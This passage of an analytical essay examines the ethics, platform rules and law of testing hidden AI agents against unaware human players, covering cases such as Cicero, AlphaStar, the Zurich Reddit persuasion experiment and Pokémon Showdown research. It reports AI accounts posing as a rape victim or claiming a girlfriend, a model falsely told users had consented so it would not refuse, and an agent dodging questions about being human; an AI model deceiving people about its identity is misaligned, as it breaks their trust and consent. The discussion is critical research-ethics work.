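Many online game players are under 18, and the exemption for benign interventions does not cover them. A different exemption covers observing children's public behavior, but only if the researchers do not take part in what they observe. A developer whose agent is playing in the match would find it hard to meet that condition, so a test that included children would usually need an IRB's review.

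Blizzard's notice does not mention a minimum age for opting in. Game companies often have a date of birth for each account, so they could limit the pool to accounts registered to adults. This would be a reasonable precaution, though a child could still use a parent's account. A developer that uses an ordinary account without the company's help cannot check other players' ages.

Getting everyone's agreement is also harder when more people share a game. In a one-against-one match, only one opponent has to opt in. The agent has six opponents in Diplomacy and seven in Hearthstone Battlegrounds, and each of them has to agree. The matchmaking system would have to fill the whole game from the opt-in pool, which means longer waits or a bigger pool.

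An agent may also affect people who never play it. Cicero won a tournament with 21 participants, so the other entrants could finish no higher than second, whether or not they had played it. An agent that changes one person's rating also slightly affects who that person plays next. Getting consent from everyone on a ladder for such small effects is impractical, and probably unnecessary if the agent plays only a few hundred games. But a tournament organizer already has a list of entrants and can ask all of them for consent, or leave the agent out of the standings.

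### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

A more recent dispute involved arguments very similar to Meta's. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

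The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments. Language models wrote some replies using only the post. For others, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

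After excluding deleted posts, the researchers had 478 observations. The personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the replies without personal details 17% and the third group 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. So the profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added almost nothing measurable. They also wrote that nobody on the forum had raised concerns that the researchers' comments might be AI-generated.

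Some of the accounts used invented personal histories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counselor and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the profiling instructions, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, presumably so that it would not refuse.

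The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said a person had checked every comment for harm.

The researchers' draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university's account is different. Ho (2025) reports that the committee had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarization, which included the Reddit experiment and three other studies. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers plainly did not follow the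 part about the rules.

The forum's users learned about the experiment from their moderators in late April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether people could still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands to the university and the researchers.

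The university had already given the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it defended publication, arguing that the study was valuable and the risks minimal. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist who serves on Switzerland's national ethics commission, said that participants have to be informed about risks "even if those risks are low". This largely agrees with the Common Rule, where minimal risk is only one of the conditions for waiving informed consent.

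The researchers also had other options. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and pointed to OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum. A copy cannot show whether a live reader would change their mind, so testing on one would not have answered quite the same question. Testing on users who had opted in might have, if the moderators had agreed to it.

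### What is different about games

Most game tests lack much of what people objected to in Zurich. A StarCraft II player does not reveal their political beliefs to an opponent or rely on the opponent's life story. Opponents are supposed to hide their plans, and a match ends within an hour. Many players use anonymous accounts and know almost nothing about the people they face. Someone who clicks "play" has already agreed to face a stranger who will try to trick and beat them.

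These differences reduce the risk. They also make authorized deception easy to arrange, because a hidden AI opponent changes little about what the player agreed to. They apply less to Cicero, which talked privately with people and tried to win their trust. Its claim to have been on the phone with its girlfriend was much less serious than posing as a rape victim, but both gave people false information about who they were dealing with.

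A player who accepts that an opponent may bluff about its army has not agreed to help a company evaluate a product. Players also have an interest in knowing whether their opponents are generally people, as r/ChangeMyView users did. A test that nobody agreed to can damage players' trust that they are facing people, even if each match was harmless.

The low stakes also make it harder to justify not asking. Players give up very little by agreeing to face an occasional unidentified AI opponent, so a developer with a large ladder and a cooperative game company should be able to find volunteers, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar.

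## What do platform rules and the law require?

The company or volunteers who run a game usually decide whether a hidden agent can play, because they can close its account as soon as they notice it. Some platforms ban automated play, some allow it on labeled accounts, and a few rarely act against it. The law matters more when the developer is a company or a university, and especially when the agent writes to people. Since August 2026, an EU rule has required developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, which is hard to reconcile with a blind test.

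### Games that ban automated play

Shadowverse: Worlds Beyond is a digital card game from the Japanese company Cygames. According to Watagee News' *シャドバWBでAIが4クラス1位！運営が事実確認、謝罪も処分は未定* (2026), its terms of use do not mention AI by name but restrict programs and bots that Cygames does not supply. yam News' *知名卡牌新作爆AI代打 玩家登頂四職業排位遭抓包道歉* (2026) identifies the clause as article 11(16) and describes it as a ban on outside tools that could interfere with normal play.

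In December 2026, a player called Eggplant used a homemade AI to reach first place in four of the game's seven class rankings within three days. *Cygames to investigate player who used a homemade AI* (Yokoyama, 2026) describes Eggplant as a Taiwanese graduate student in theoretical physics and space science who studies machine learning as a hobby. Eggplant built the program mainly on a home computer with an ordinary gaming graphics card, and later bought a second-hand one. The program used ideas from AlphaGo and chess engines, with added parts to handle hidden cards.

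Eggplant topped the first ranking on 2 December, the second on 3 December and two more on 4 December, and was aiming for all seven. Other players grew suspicious because Eggplant had climbed so quickly and the mouse cursor was in the same position in several of Eggplant's screenshots. On 5 December, Eggplant admitted using AI. The next day, Eggplant apologized, said it had been unfair to opponents to compete for rank while hiding the AI, and gave up the attempt. Eggplant also postponed releasing the model and let Cygames decide what to do about the account and its results.

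Cygames announced an investigation on 6 December and had not decided on a penalty by the next day. Players replying to the announcement called for tough measures, such as a tournament ban. It is unclear from the reports whether the program operated the game itself or only told Eggplant what to play, but a clause against outside programs could cover both.

Watagee News reports that Eggplant got the idea from a Go AI that had played anonymously online. This was probably AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind had secretly run on Go servers almost exactly ten years earlier. But the professionals who played Master had chosen to play its account, while the matchmaking system assigned Eggplant's opponents. Eggplant was also taking ranking places that other people were competing for.

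A developer can also lose control of an agent. A group of hobbyists trained Nexto, a bot for the car-soccer game Rocket League, in simulated games, and Gizmodo reports that they did not mean it for open play. The tools they used, RLGym and RLBot, had restrictions against playing online. But Gameranx reports that Aech, one of RLGym's developers, said other people had written tools without those restrictions. *Rocket League AI Bot Deployed By Cheaters In Ranked* describes players meeting what they believed were disguised Nexto bots in ranked matches.

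GameSpot reports that Psyonix, the game's developer, had been investigating since late 2022 but waited to comment until it was ready to act. In January 2023 it banned a number of accounts, let players report others for cheating and said it was working on new anti-cheat features. In a later article, Insider Gaming still blamed bots, along with attacks on players' connections, for ruining ranked matches.

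Aech told PC Gamer that many variants of Nexto were unlikely because the bot had been "exceptionally hard to make", but expected someone to train a better one eventually. Nexto's developers planned to keep their next bot within their group, according to *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League*.

To an opponent, a match against a cheater using Nexto looks much like a match against AlphaStar. The important differences are that AlphaStar's opponents had opted in and Blizzard had approved the test. Where a platform bans bots, a researcher needs at least the operator's permission, even for good science.

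### Labeled accounts on Lichess

Lichess, a free chess site run by volunteers, has a separate type of account for programs, marked with a BOT tag. When it introduced these accounts, Lichess let bots send and accept challenges and play rated games, but kept them out of tournaments, leaderboards and the pools in which the site pairs players automatically. A person plays a labeled bot only if one of them challenges the other. The tag discloses the bot in each match, and the person can decline to play.

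On Lichess, people win or lose only half the usual rating points against a bot. Lichess explained that these games still affect people's ratings because a bot's rating is reliable only if its opponents play their best, and people try harder when their own rating is at stake. It had once tried to rate its built-in computer opponent, but people did not take those games seriously.

In the earlier example, a player rated 1500 lost 10 points to a strong agent on a new account. Halving would reduce that loss to 5 points. The developer of a hidden agent can't halve the loss during a test, because an unusually small rating change would reveal the agent, but the developer could ask the platform to restore the points afterward.

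Labels also help Lichess catch cheaters. It analyzes the quality and timing of moves on its server, and gathers other evidence through its website or app. A program connected directly to the server would avoid the website and app checks, so Lichess initially let only bot accounts connect that way. It later added a separate connection for people who play on electronic boards.

Lichess' *Fair Play* rules forbid computer help in live games between people, and programs that operate the site's ordinary playing interface. They also forbid people from using a chess engine against a bot account. If DeepMind had put AlphaGo's secret account on a chess site with these rules, that would have been cheating.

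The main drawback of Lichess's system for researchers is that the bot only plays people who are willing to play a bot, so its rating is weaker evidence of how it would do against opponents chosen by a matchmaking system.

### Research agents on Pokémon Showdown

Pokémon Showdown is a free, fan-made site for Pokémon battles. Its published rules don't restrict automated play, and its code repository links to a guide to making battle bots. Hobbyists run bots openly, and the maker of one presented it on the community's forum, Smogon, in *(Re-)Introducing Foul Play*.

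Researchers use the ladder too. *PokeLLMon* (2024) reports that a language-model agent played 105 ladder battles against random people over two days and won 48.6%. For *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025), researchers entered agents in ranked battles for periods of four to eight days, with samples of at least 400 battles. Neither paper's description of these battles mentions notifying opponents.

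Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, is explicit that opponents "were not told that they faced a program". Between July and September 2026, Yu's agent played just under 2,000 ladder games in VGC, the official two-against-two format. In the two main test runs it won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets, and at its best it briefly entered the format's top 500. Yu did not ask for permission in advance and gives three reasons for thinking the test was acceptable:

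- Showdown's published rules do not restrict automated play.
- Showdown's stated concern about bots was that they distort the statistics Smogon uses to sort Pokémon into tiers, and the VGC format doesn't use those tiers.
- Other researchers had already tested agents on the same ladder.

The first reason is good evidence that Yu broke no platform rule, but it does not show that the opponents consented. The second is too narrow. Smogon's tiers depend on how often people use each Pokémon, so a bot that plays all day with the same team can change which Pokémon other people may use. But in *Proposal Ladder Bots and Usage-Based Tiering*, the policy discussion that Yu cites, users also complained that people used bots to collect information about tournament rivals' teams, and that some bots took as long as possible over each turn until opponents quit. One user had met the same bot in three of five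 games late at night and would rather have waited much longer for a person.

Yu's agent avoided some of these problems. It played one set at a time, never lost on time in the reported runs, and forfeited games it could not handle instead of stalling. It still took up the time of people who might have preferred a human opponent.

The third reason is the weakest. *PokéChamp* (2025), one of the earlier papers Yu cites, urges researchers to limit testing on the ladder because the tests could contaminate the site's data and overwhelm people with AI opponents. It recommends testing agents against other agents instead, which would protect players but would not show how an agent performs against people.

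Showdown's staff had ruled out a blanket ban on bots as technically impossible, according to a later post in *Proposal Ladder Bots and Usage-Based Tiering*. Some users still proposed a ban to discourage people from running bots. Others wanted a register of bots or a system like Lichess's, and one asked what an honest bot could do that several people sharing an account could not. Yu reports that the review ended in April 2026 with technical limits on ladder bots and no change to the rules.

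Yu contacted the staff in August, after the ladder games had begun. They did not object to Yu releasing the agent's code but said they would probably revise their policy on bot accounts soon. Yu plans to remove the code that connects to the live ladder, and to withhold the trained networks while people still play the format the networks were trained for. The Nexto case suggests that withholding the networks is the more useful precaution, since other people can write their own connection code. But Yu's main training run took only about 265 hours of GPU time, so a determined hobbyist could probably repeat it.

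Yu also ran an open test, which shows that a single researcher can find volunteers. People accepted 83 private challenge matches knowing they were playing an AI agent, and received a summary of its reasoning after each game. The agent won 64% of those games, compared with 53% and 56% in the two main ladder runs. The difference does not measure the effect of disclosure, because the challengers may have been weaker or may have brought different teams.

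### The EU's disclosure rule

Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that those people are informed that they are interacting with an AI. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The information must be clear and reach people no later than their first interaction. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

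The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not this one.

Providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This exception covers most computer-controlled characters in games, but not a hidden agent on a ladder where people expect human opponents, since a blind test only works if the agent is not obviously an AI.

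An agent that chats with players, as Cicero did, clearly "interacts" with people under the Act. An opponent that never writes anything probably does too, but the Act does not define the word, and a regulator or court could decide otherwise. Players respond directly to each other's moves, and the Act's preamble explains the rule by the risk of impersonation and deception, which a silent agent on a human-looking account can also create. A developer could still argue that the rule is aimed at chatbots and that exchanging moves is not communication. The broader reading would not force games to label every computer-controlled monster, because it is already obvious that those are not people.

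An opt-in pool may not satisfy Article 50 either. A regulator might accept a general warning given in advance, but the wording of the Act suggests otherwise, since people must be informed that they *are* interacting with an AI. Article 50 also does not let people waive this requirement. Having players agree beforehand not to know best fits research ethics, but it could therefore break the EU rule. So could an experiment that labels the agent for only half of its opponents.

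The rule also does little about cheaters. Nexto's makers intended it for practice, where people know they are playing a bot, and Article 50(1) places the duty on providers, not on someone who takes a bot into ranked play. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of users. Platforms therefore have to deal with cheaters themselves.

### Research and live testing

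One of the EU AI Act's two research exclusions, Article 2(6), covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a university builds for one study and then retires could well qualify. A company that also planned to sell its agent would have a harder case, because research would no longer be the sole purpose.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which seems to include testing on a public ladder.

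A developer could still challenge this limit. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather reliable data and to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A developer who only wants a rating is not checking compliance, so the limit might not apply to them. This argument follows the wording of the definition, but a regulator would have good reason to reject it, because a developer who tested an agent on the public without checking its compliance would have fewer duties than one who did check.

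Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act set consent rules for live tests, but only for listed high-risk systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. An ordinary game opponent is not on the list. Developers of listed systems must normally submit a testing plan for approval and get people's informed consent, which includes explaining the test's purpose, its expected length and the right to withdraw without penalty.

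The Act may require a developer running a live test in a game to tell players that an opponent is an AI, but it does not require the developer to ask whether they want to take part. By contrast, the research-ethics rules discussed earlier can allow researchers to hide the agent if players have agreed to that.

### US bot laws

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrow. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only where the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote in an election. Disclosing the bot avoids liability. A hidden agent built only to win a match does not try to influence sales or votes, but one that persuaded opponents to buy items in the game might be covered.

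Newer state laws mostly concern consumers and companion chatbots. A 2025 Maine law prohibits using chatbots in trade in ways that could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a person, unless the business tells them otherwise. Utah requires businesses to disclose generative AI in consumer transactions when someone clearly asks. Neither law clearly applies to a free ranked match, but both would be more likely to apply if a developer used matches to promote a product.

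California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would think it was. The law applies to systems that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes video-game bots that only discuss the game and cannot hold conversations on unrelated topics. An agent that told people about its girlfriend, as Cicero did, would have trouble qualifying for this exclusion, but one such remark would not be enough to make it a companion chatbot under the law.

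### Replays and chat logs

A hidden test also creates records of the human players. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, is personal data. A replay linked to a username often counts, because the platform can connect the username to an email address or payment. Chat logs are more sensitive, since people may mention their real name, health or politics.

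Removing usernames helps anonymize a record but is not always enough, as AlphaStar's privacy policy acknowledged. Yu's logs contain opponents' usernames, but Yu says any released version will omit them.

A developer needs a legal basis for using players' personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the player's own interests and rights do not outweigh. Whether they outweigh it depends partly on what the player could reasonably expect. Players on many ladders expect opponents to save replays, so keeping a record of moves is fairly easy to justify, but they do not usually expect an opponent to record private negotiations for a company's research. A site's terms don't settle whether the developer has a legal basis. Lichess's *Terms of Service*, for example, give the site a broad license to reuse and publish games, but a copyright license is not a legal basis for using personal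 data.

The developer also has to tell players who is using their data and why. Article 14 of the GDPR allows an exception when a researcher gets the data from someone other than the person it describes and telling that person would seriously impair the research. Article 13, which covers data collected directly from the person, has no such exception as adopted, and European regulators apply it to data collected by observing someone. A developer whose agent records its own matches therefore seems to have to notify the other players.

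The requirement to notify players about data use is easier to combine with a blind test than the AI Act's rule, because the notice has to explain how the data will be used but does not have to identify the match. The platform could show the notice to every player before the test starts.

A hobbyist who keeps replays for personal use is normally outside the GDPR, but publishing identifiable logs online could bring them within it.

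### A language-model agent on a European ladder

Suppose a company in Berlin puts a language-model agent on the European ladder of a strategy game in November 2026. The agent plays 200 ranked matches from an ordinary-looking account and negotiates with opponents in writing. If they ask whether it is human, it changes the subject. The company plans to publish the results and later sell the agent as a practice partner.

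If the platform's rules ban bots, the operator can close the account and cancel its results. If they require bots to be labeled, as on Lichess, the company has to label its agent. If the operator permits the test or has no rule on bots, the test does not break the platform's rules, but the company still has to follow the law.

The AI Act probably requires disclosure in every match. The agent writes to people, so it almost certainly counts as interacting with them, and its account hides that it is an AI. Because a sale is planned, the company would find it hard to use the exclusion for pure research. It could rely on the exclusion for testing before a product's release, but would have to show that matches on a public ladder do not count as testing in real-world conditions. An opt-in pool would make the test fairer but might not meet the disclosure rule. The special consent rules would not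 apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system.

California's bot law would apply only if some opponents were in California and the agent was trying to sell something or influence an election. The GDPR would apply to all the opponents' data. The company would need a notice about its use of replays and messages, a legal basis for keeping them, and a way to handle requests for access or deletion.

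If the agent could not send messages, the company could argue that it did not interact with people, though that argument is uncertain. If a university built the agent only for a study, with no plan to turn it into a product, the case for the research exclusion would be much stronger. The commercial language model underneath would still be subject to the Act's rules for such models, but the university could argue that its agent was a separate system built solely for research.

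A company can avoid relying on any of these arguments by labeling the agent as an AI at the start of each match. It would then be measuring how people play when they know their opponent is an AI, and customers using the agent as a practice partner would know this too.

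## What do hidden agents do to the people who play them?

People who play a hidden agent can lose rating points, time and tournament places. The experience can also affect how much they enjoy the game, how good they think they are and whether they trust other players. Nobody appears to have published a study of how AlphaStar, Cicero, DeepNash or AlphaGo Master affected the people they played. The rating loss can be calculated, but the evidence on the other effects comes from other games and laboratory experiments.

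### Rating points, time and prizes

Suppose a player rated 1500 loses to an agent that plays at the level of 2000, on a ladder that uses Elo ratings with $K = 32$. If the agent's account is new and also shows 1500, the player's expected score is 0.5, so the player loses 32 × 0.5 = 16 points. If the account shows the agent's true level, the expected score is about 0.053 and the player loses about 1.7 points.

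Opponents lose no rating points on average to an agent whose rating is accurate. A 1500 player would beat an agent rated 2000 about once in 19 games and gain about 30 points, which makes up for the 18 defeats. Opponents lose points on average only while the agent is underrated. If everyone has the same $K$, every point an account gains comes from its opponents, so when an account climbs from 1500 to 2000, its opponents lose 500 points in total. If three new accounts make the same climb, their opponents lose 1,500.

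This is a good reason not to test a strong agent on new accounts. DeepMind probably spared weaker players some lopsided defeats when it switched to accounts with realistic starting ratings for AlphaStar's final version.

Frequent players recover lost rating points quickly. A player whose rating is 16 points too low gets slightly easier opponents and wins slightly more than half the time. With $K = 32$, this closes about 5% of the remaining gap per game on average, so the player regains half the loss after about 15 games. Someone who plays two games a month would need more than seven months to regain that much.

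Real ladders differ from plain Elo in how they treat new accounts and in what they base rankings on. PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooting game with up to 100 players in a match, ranks people mainly by how long they survive and partly by how many opponents they kill, according to *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020). The 16 points are therefore only an illustration, but in any system that uses displayed ratings to predict results, opponents will lose more points to an underrated agent than to a correctly rated one.

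The games took little of people's time. Cicero's human opponents spent at most 480 hours in total on its league games. TavernAgent's 392 Hearthstone games had 2,744 opponent slots. Most of these people would have played somebody else anyway, so they lost out only if they would have preferred that game.

A lost prize is harder to restore than a lost rating point. In September 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional secretly used an AI program during an online match in a tournament with $175,000 in prizes. She confessed two months later. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found that her first 50 moves in that match were much closer to a strong program's standard than her moves in 51 other games. Developers should keep hidden agents out of events with prizes, because an organizer can disqualify a player who confesses but cannot replay the rest of the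 tournament.

### Enjoyment

People seem to enjoy a game less when the opponent is a computer. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and combined the results of nine. The loss of enjoyment was medium to large by the usual standards for effect sizes.

This finding would give a developer only a weak defense of secrecy. People who don't know they are playing a machine may avoid the disappointment, but the finding also suggests that many players would rather face a person, and hiding the agent takes that choice away from them.

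In the racing-game experiment in *The Social Facilitation of Performance, Emotions, and Motivation*, 97 Gulf Arab women had about the same finishing times and general hostility whether they raced against people or game characters, but their feelings towards the opponents differed. The similar times are modest evidence that disclosure may not affect performance much in some competitive games.

Learning agents can also be hard to notice. In *Bot or not*, a four-week field study with 312 people, researchers simulated replacing a human player in an online fighting game with a bot that had learned to play like that person. The remaining players could not tell these bots from the originals, though they did notice bots that followed simple rules. People who detected a learned bot did not perceive a bigger change in performance or predictability than people who thought everyone was human. An agent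 like this may have little effect on how a match feels, but it could still affect players through the result or if they later find out about it.

### The bots in PUBG: Battlegrounds

The best evidence on hidden opponents at scale comes from PUBG, a commercial game. By 2020, beginners were losing so often to experienced players that many gave up. The developer began adding bots to some ordinary matches and made them slightly worse than the average person. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), players knew that a match contained bots but could not tell which opponents were bots. They could also choose human-only modes.

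Zhechao Yang of George Mason University studied the change with Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu of the University of Florida, in *Interlopers or Catalysts?*. They followed 3,798 people who played on PCs between December 2019 and August 2020. They compared people who began playing matches with bots with people who kept to human-only matches, using a model of this form:

$$\log(y_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{it} + X_{it} + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

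$y_{it}$ is how much player $i$ played in week $t$, and $A_{it}$ changes from 0 to 1 when that player starts playing matches with bots. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each person's usual habits, and $\delta_t$ for anything that affected everyone in the same week, such as a lockdown. $X_{it}$ stands for other measured factors and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. The estimated effect of the bots is $\beta_1$.

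George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Games per week | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| All play | +16.7% | +49.3% |
| Play with friends | +8.8% | +27.7% |

Some news coverage garbled the last figure. The 28% refers to time, but Łysoń (2026), in *Wpuścili boty między graczy. Wynik zaskoczył nawet badaczy*, for example, reported 28% more matches with friends, about three times the study's estimate.

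The percentages also make the effect sound bigger than it was. *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* estimates the gain at about 2.5 minutes a week. People who later met bots had averaged about 3 minutes a week beforehand, including weeks when they did not play.

The effect had the same direction in all the researchers' checks, but its size varied. They explain that percentages from this kind of model are unreliable when many values are zero. The estimated increase in games was 78% with an alternative model and about 8% with another, which controlled for US COVID-19 cases instead of for each week separately.

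The comparison has other weaknesses:

- **People were not assigned to the two groups at random.** Those who later met bots already played more. The researchers matched similar players and got similar results, and past habits did not consistently predict who would meet bots or when. But a person's reasons for choosing a mode don't show up in game statistics.
- **The first week exaggerates the effect.** A player can only meet bots for the first time in a week when they play, so that week is always an active one. The share of matches played with friends was about 33 percentage points higher in that week, but only 8 to 11 points higher in each of the next eight.
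- **The evidence on confidence is indirect.** The researchers think that easier wins made people more confident. They inferred confidence mainly from how far away players were when they killed opponents, which could also increase because bots are easy targets. They did interview ten players, and one said that beating bots after a bad run helped.
- **No group played against marked bots.** The study estimates the effect of adding weak, unmarked opponents, so it cannot show how much of that effect came from hiding them.

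The bots may not have been learning agents. The researchers write that the bots could learn, but cite only a news story for this. A hand-written program with poor aim could also have given beginners some easy wins.

### Help for beginners or covert manipulation?

On a charitable reading, the bots worked like a tutorial. The developer said openly that they were for less skilled players, and novices benefited most. Yang argues that experienced players gained too, because beginners who stayed long enough to improve became worthwhile opponents. Anyone who disliked playing with bots could choose human-only modes, and players could identify the bots in the match records afterwards.

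One criticism is that the developer gave people false victories to keep them playing. Łysoń raises the comparison with a slot machine that pays out small rewards. An article at Game Developer, a trade site, describes forum users who accept that a match contained bots but insist that the opponents they killed were human. Its author thinks the bots have served their purpose when players believe this. Inven Global's *Are there bots in PUBG* adds that players are more likely to meet bots after a losing streak or a long break, although the developer has not published the details. Players might be about to quit at these times.

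The data fit both readings, because longer play can be good for the company without being good for the player. The study measured how much people played, which doesn't distinguish someone who is glad to have found a hobby from someone who wishes they had stopped an hour earlier.

The case for hiding the bots depends largely on whether marked bots would have worked as well. Yang thinks wins would mean less to players if the bots were obviously artificial. If so, part of the benefit comes from players wrongly believing they have beaten a person, which supports the critics. Beginners get real practice either way. A fair compromise would be to mark the bots clearly on the results screen after each match, so players would not have to search the records.

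Laboratories usually hope the agents they test will win, whereas PUBG's bots were meant to lose. If beating a supposed human makes people more confident, losing badly to one could make them less confident. AlphaStar's second version won 88% of its games, and some of its opponents may have concluded that they had become worse at StarCraft. Nobody has tested this, but a message soon afterwards saying they had played an AI would at least give those players the right explanation for their loss.

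### Trust in other players

*To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) comes closest to showing what happens when people learn that they have unknowingly played a machine. The researchers recruited 261 people, mostly students, at a Berkeley laboratory that normally forbids deception. In the game, one player could send up to $20 to a partner. The researchers tripled the money sent, and the partner decided how much to return.

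The partner was another participant for 132 people. The other 129 also thought they were playing another participant, but their partner was a computer that imitated earlier human players. The researchers told them the truth while they waited to be paid and asked for permission to use their data, which everyone gave.

A few weeks later, a different researcher invited all 261 people to another experiment:

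| | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who returned | 58% | 51% |
| Women who returned | 66% | 43% |
| Men who returned | 48% | 65% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The drop among women is stronger evidence, and it remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, while the rise among men did not. Deceived people who had also earned little seemed less willing to return, but that result was also no longer significant after the correction. If it is real, giving people back their lost rating points might make them less resentful of a hidden agent.

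Deceived people who returned for a second experiment mostly behaved normally. In a prisoner's dilemma, 68% of them chose not to cooperate, compared with 65% of the others. The researchers had expected a larger difference because deceived people might suspect they were playing a computer again. The deceived people also made more inconsistent choices between gambles, perhaps because they took the second experiment less seriously. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes another study, in which suspecting deception made no measurable difference to behavior in laboratory tasks.

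These results suggest that one disclosed deception does limited damage. But they may not hold for a game's ladder, where people may play in the evenings for years, because a paid experiment is an unusual event run by strangers. People's willingness to return to a laboratory is also weak evidence that they would trust other players.

Hidden agents can harm that trust even among people who never meet one. Suppose that one match in 1,000 has a hidden agent, and that players become suspicious in 90% of those matches and in 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 matches, they would rightly suspect an agent 90 times and wrongly suspect a human 999 times. Some of those humans would face accusations or hostile reports. Keeping the agent rare therefore reduces the direct harm but increases the share of suspicions that are false.

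When bots are common, suspicion is usually justified. Таран (2026), in *Analyst discovers thousands of bots in ranked Dota 2 matches*, reports that the analyst Ben Steenhuisen had identified 24,779 bot accounts since mid-January. By his count, 21.3% of games in February involved bots. At that rate, the same players would be right about 24 times for every mistake. A laboratory's few hundred games can hardly change the odds of meeting a bot. But if a respected company hides an agent without asking, the game's operator may find it harder to argue that other people shouldn't do the same.

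Hidden agents might also lead players to cheat, if those players regard the agents as cheating. The PUBG study of cheating found that players took it up after seeing it or suffering from it. That study did not involve AI agents, so it is only an analogy.

### What Go professionals learned

Professional Go players improved after strong programs appeared, and one might count this as a benefit of tests like AlphaGo Master's. The timing suggests otherwise. Shin, Kim and Kim compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with the moves a strong program would have chosen. For each move they calculated

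$$\Delta = V(a_{\text{AI}}) - V(a_{\text{human}})$$

where $V$ is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. A smaller $\Delta$ means a better human move. The average was about 3.5 percentage points.

The gap hardly changed between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and October 2017, a period that includes all 60 of Master's games. It then fell markedly for the first 50 moves of a game, after the release of Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could use. Master had shown players only its moves, but with Leela Zero and the study tools that followed, they could enter their own positions, try different moves and see how each changed the estimated chance of winning.

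Professionals may have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, so the researchers looked at players who were doing compulsory military service and had little access to the new programs. Those players did not improve significantly. They were also cut off from other players' discussions, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the software. But players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, showed no comparable disadvantage, which makes access to the programs the most likely explanation.

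Memorization does not fully explain the improvement. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality changed little before 2016 and then rose sharply. It rose even among the moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60% of the total, and in positions too far into the game for anyone to have memorized. Players also left familiar sequences earlier.

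Some changes in professional Go began before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on each other in games from 1980 to 2026. This kind of complexity began to increase after 2008, when programs were still much weaker, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It describes style more than skill, since beginners' games score higher on it than masters' games. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research finding that players converged on fewer patterns, so the programs may have narrowed the game in some ways while improving it in others.

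None of these gains required secrecy. DeepMind could have published the same moves from openly announced games, and players learned most from programs they knew were programs. StarCraft players may have learned less from AlphaStar because DeepMind gave them its replays but no way to analyze their own games with it.

### How a developer could measure the effects

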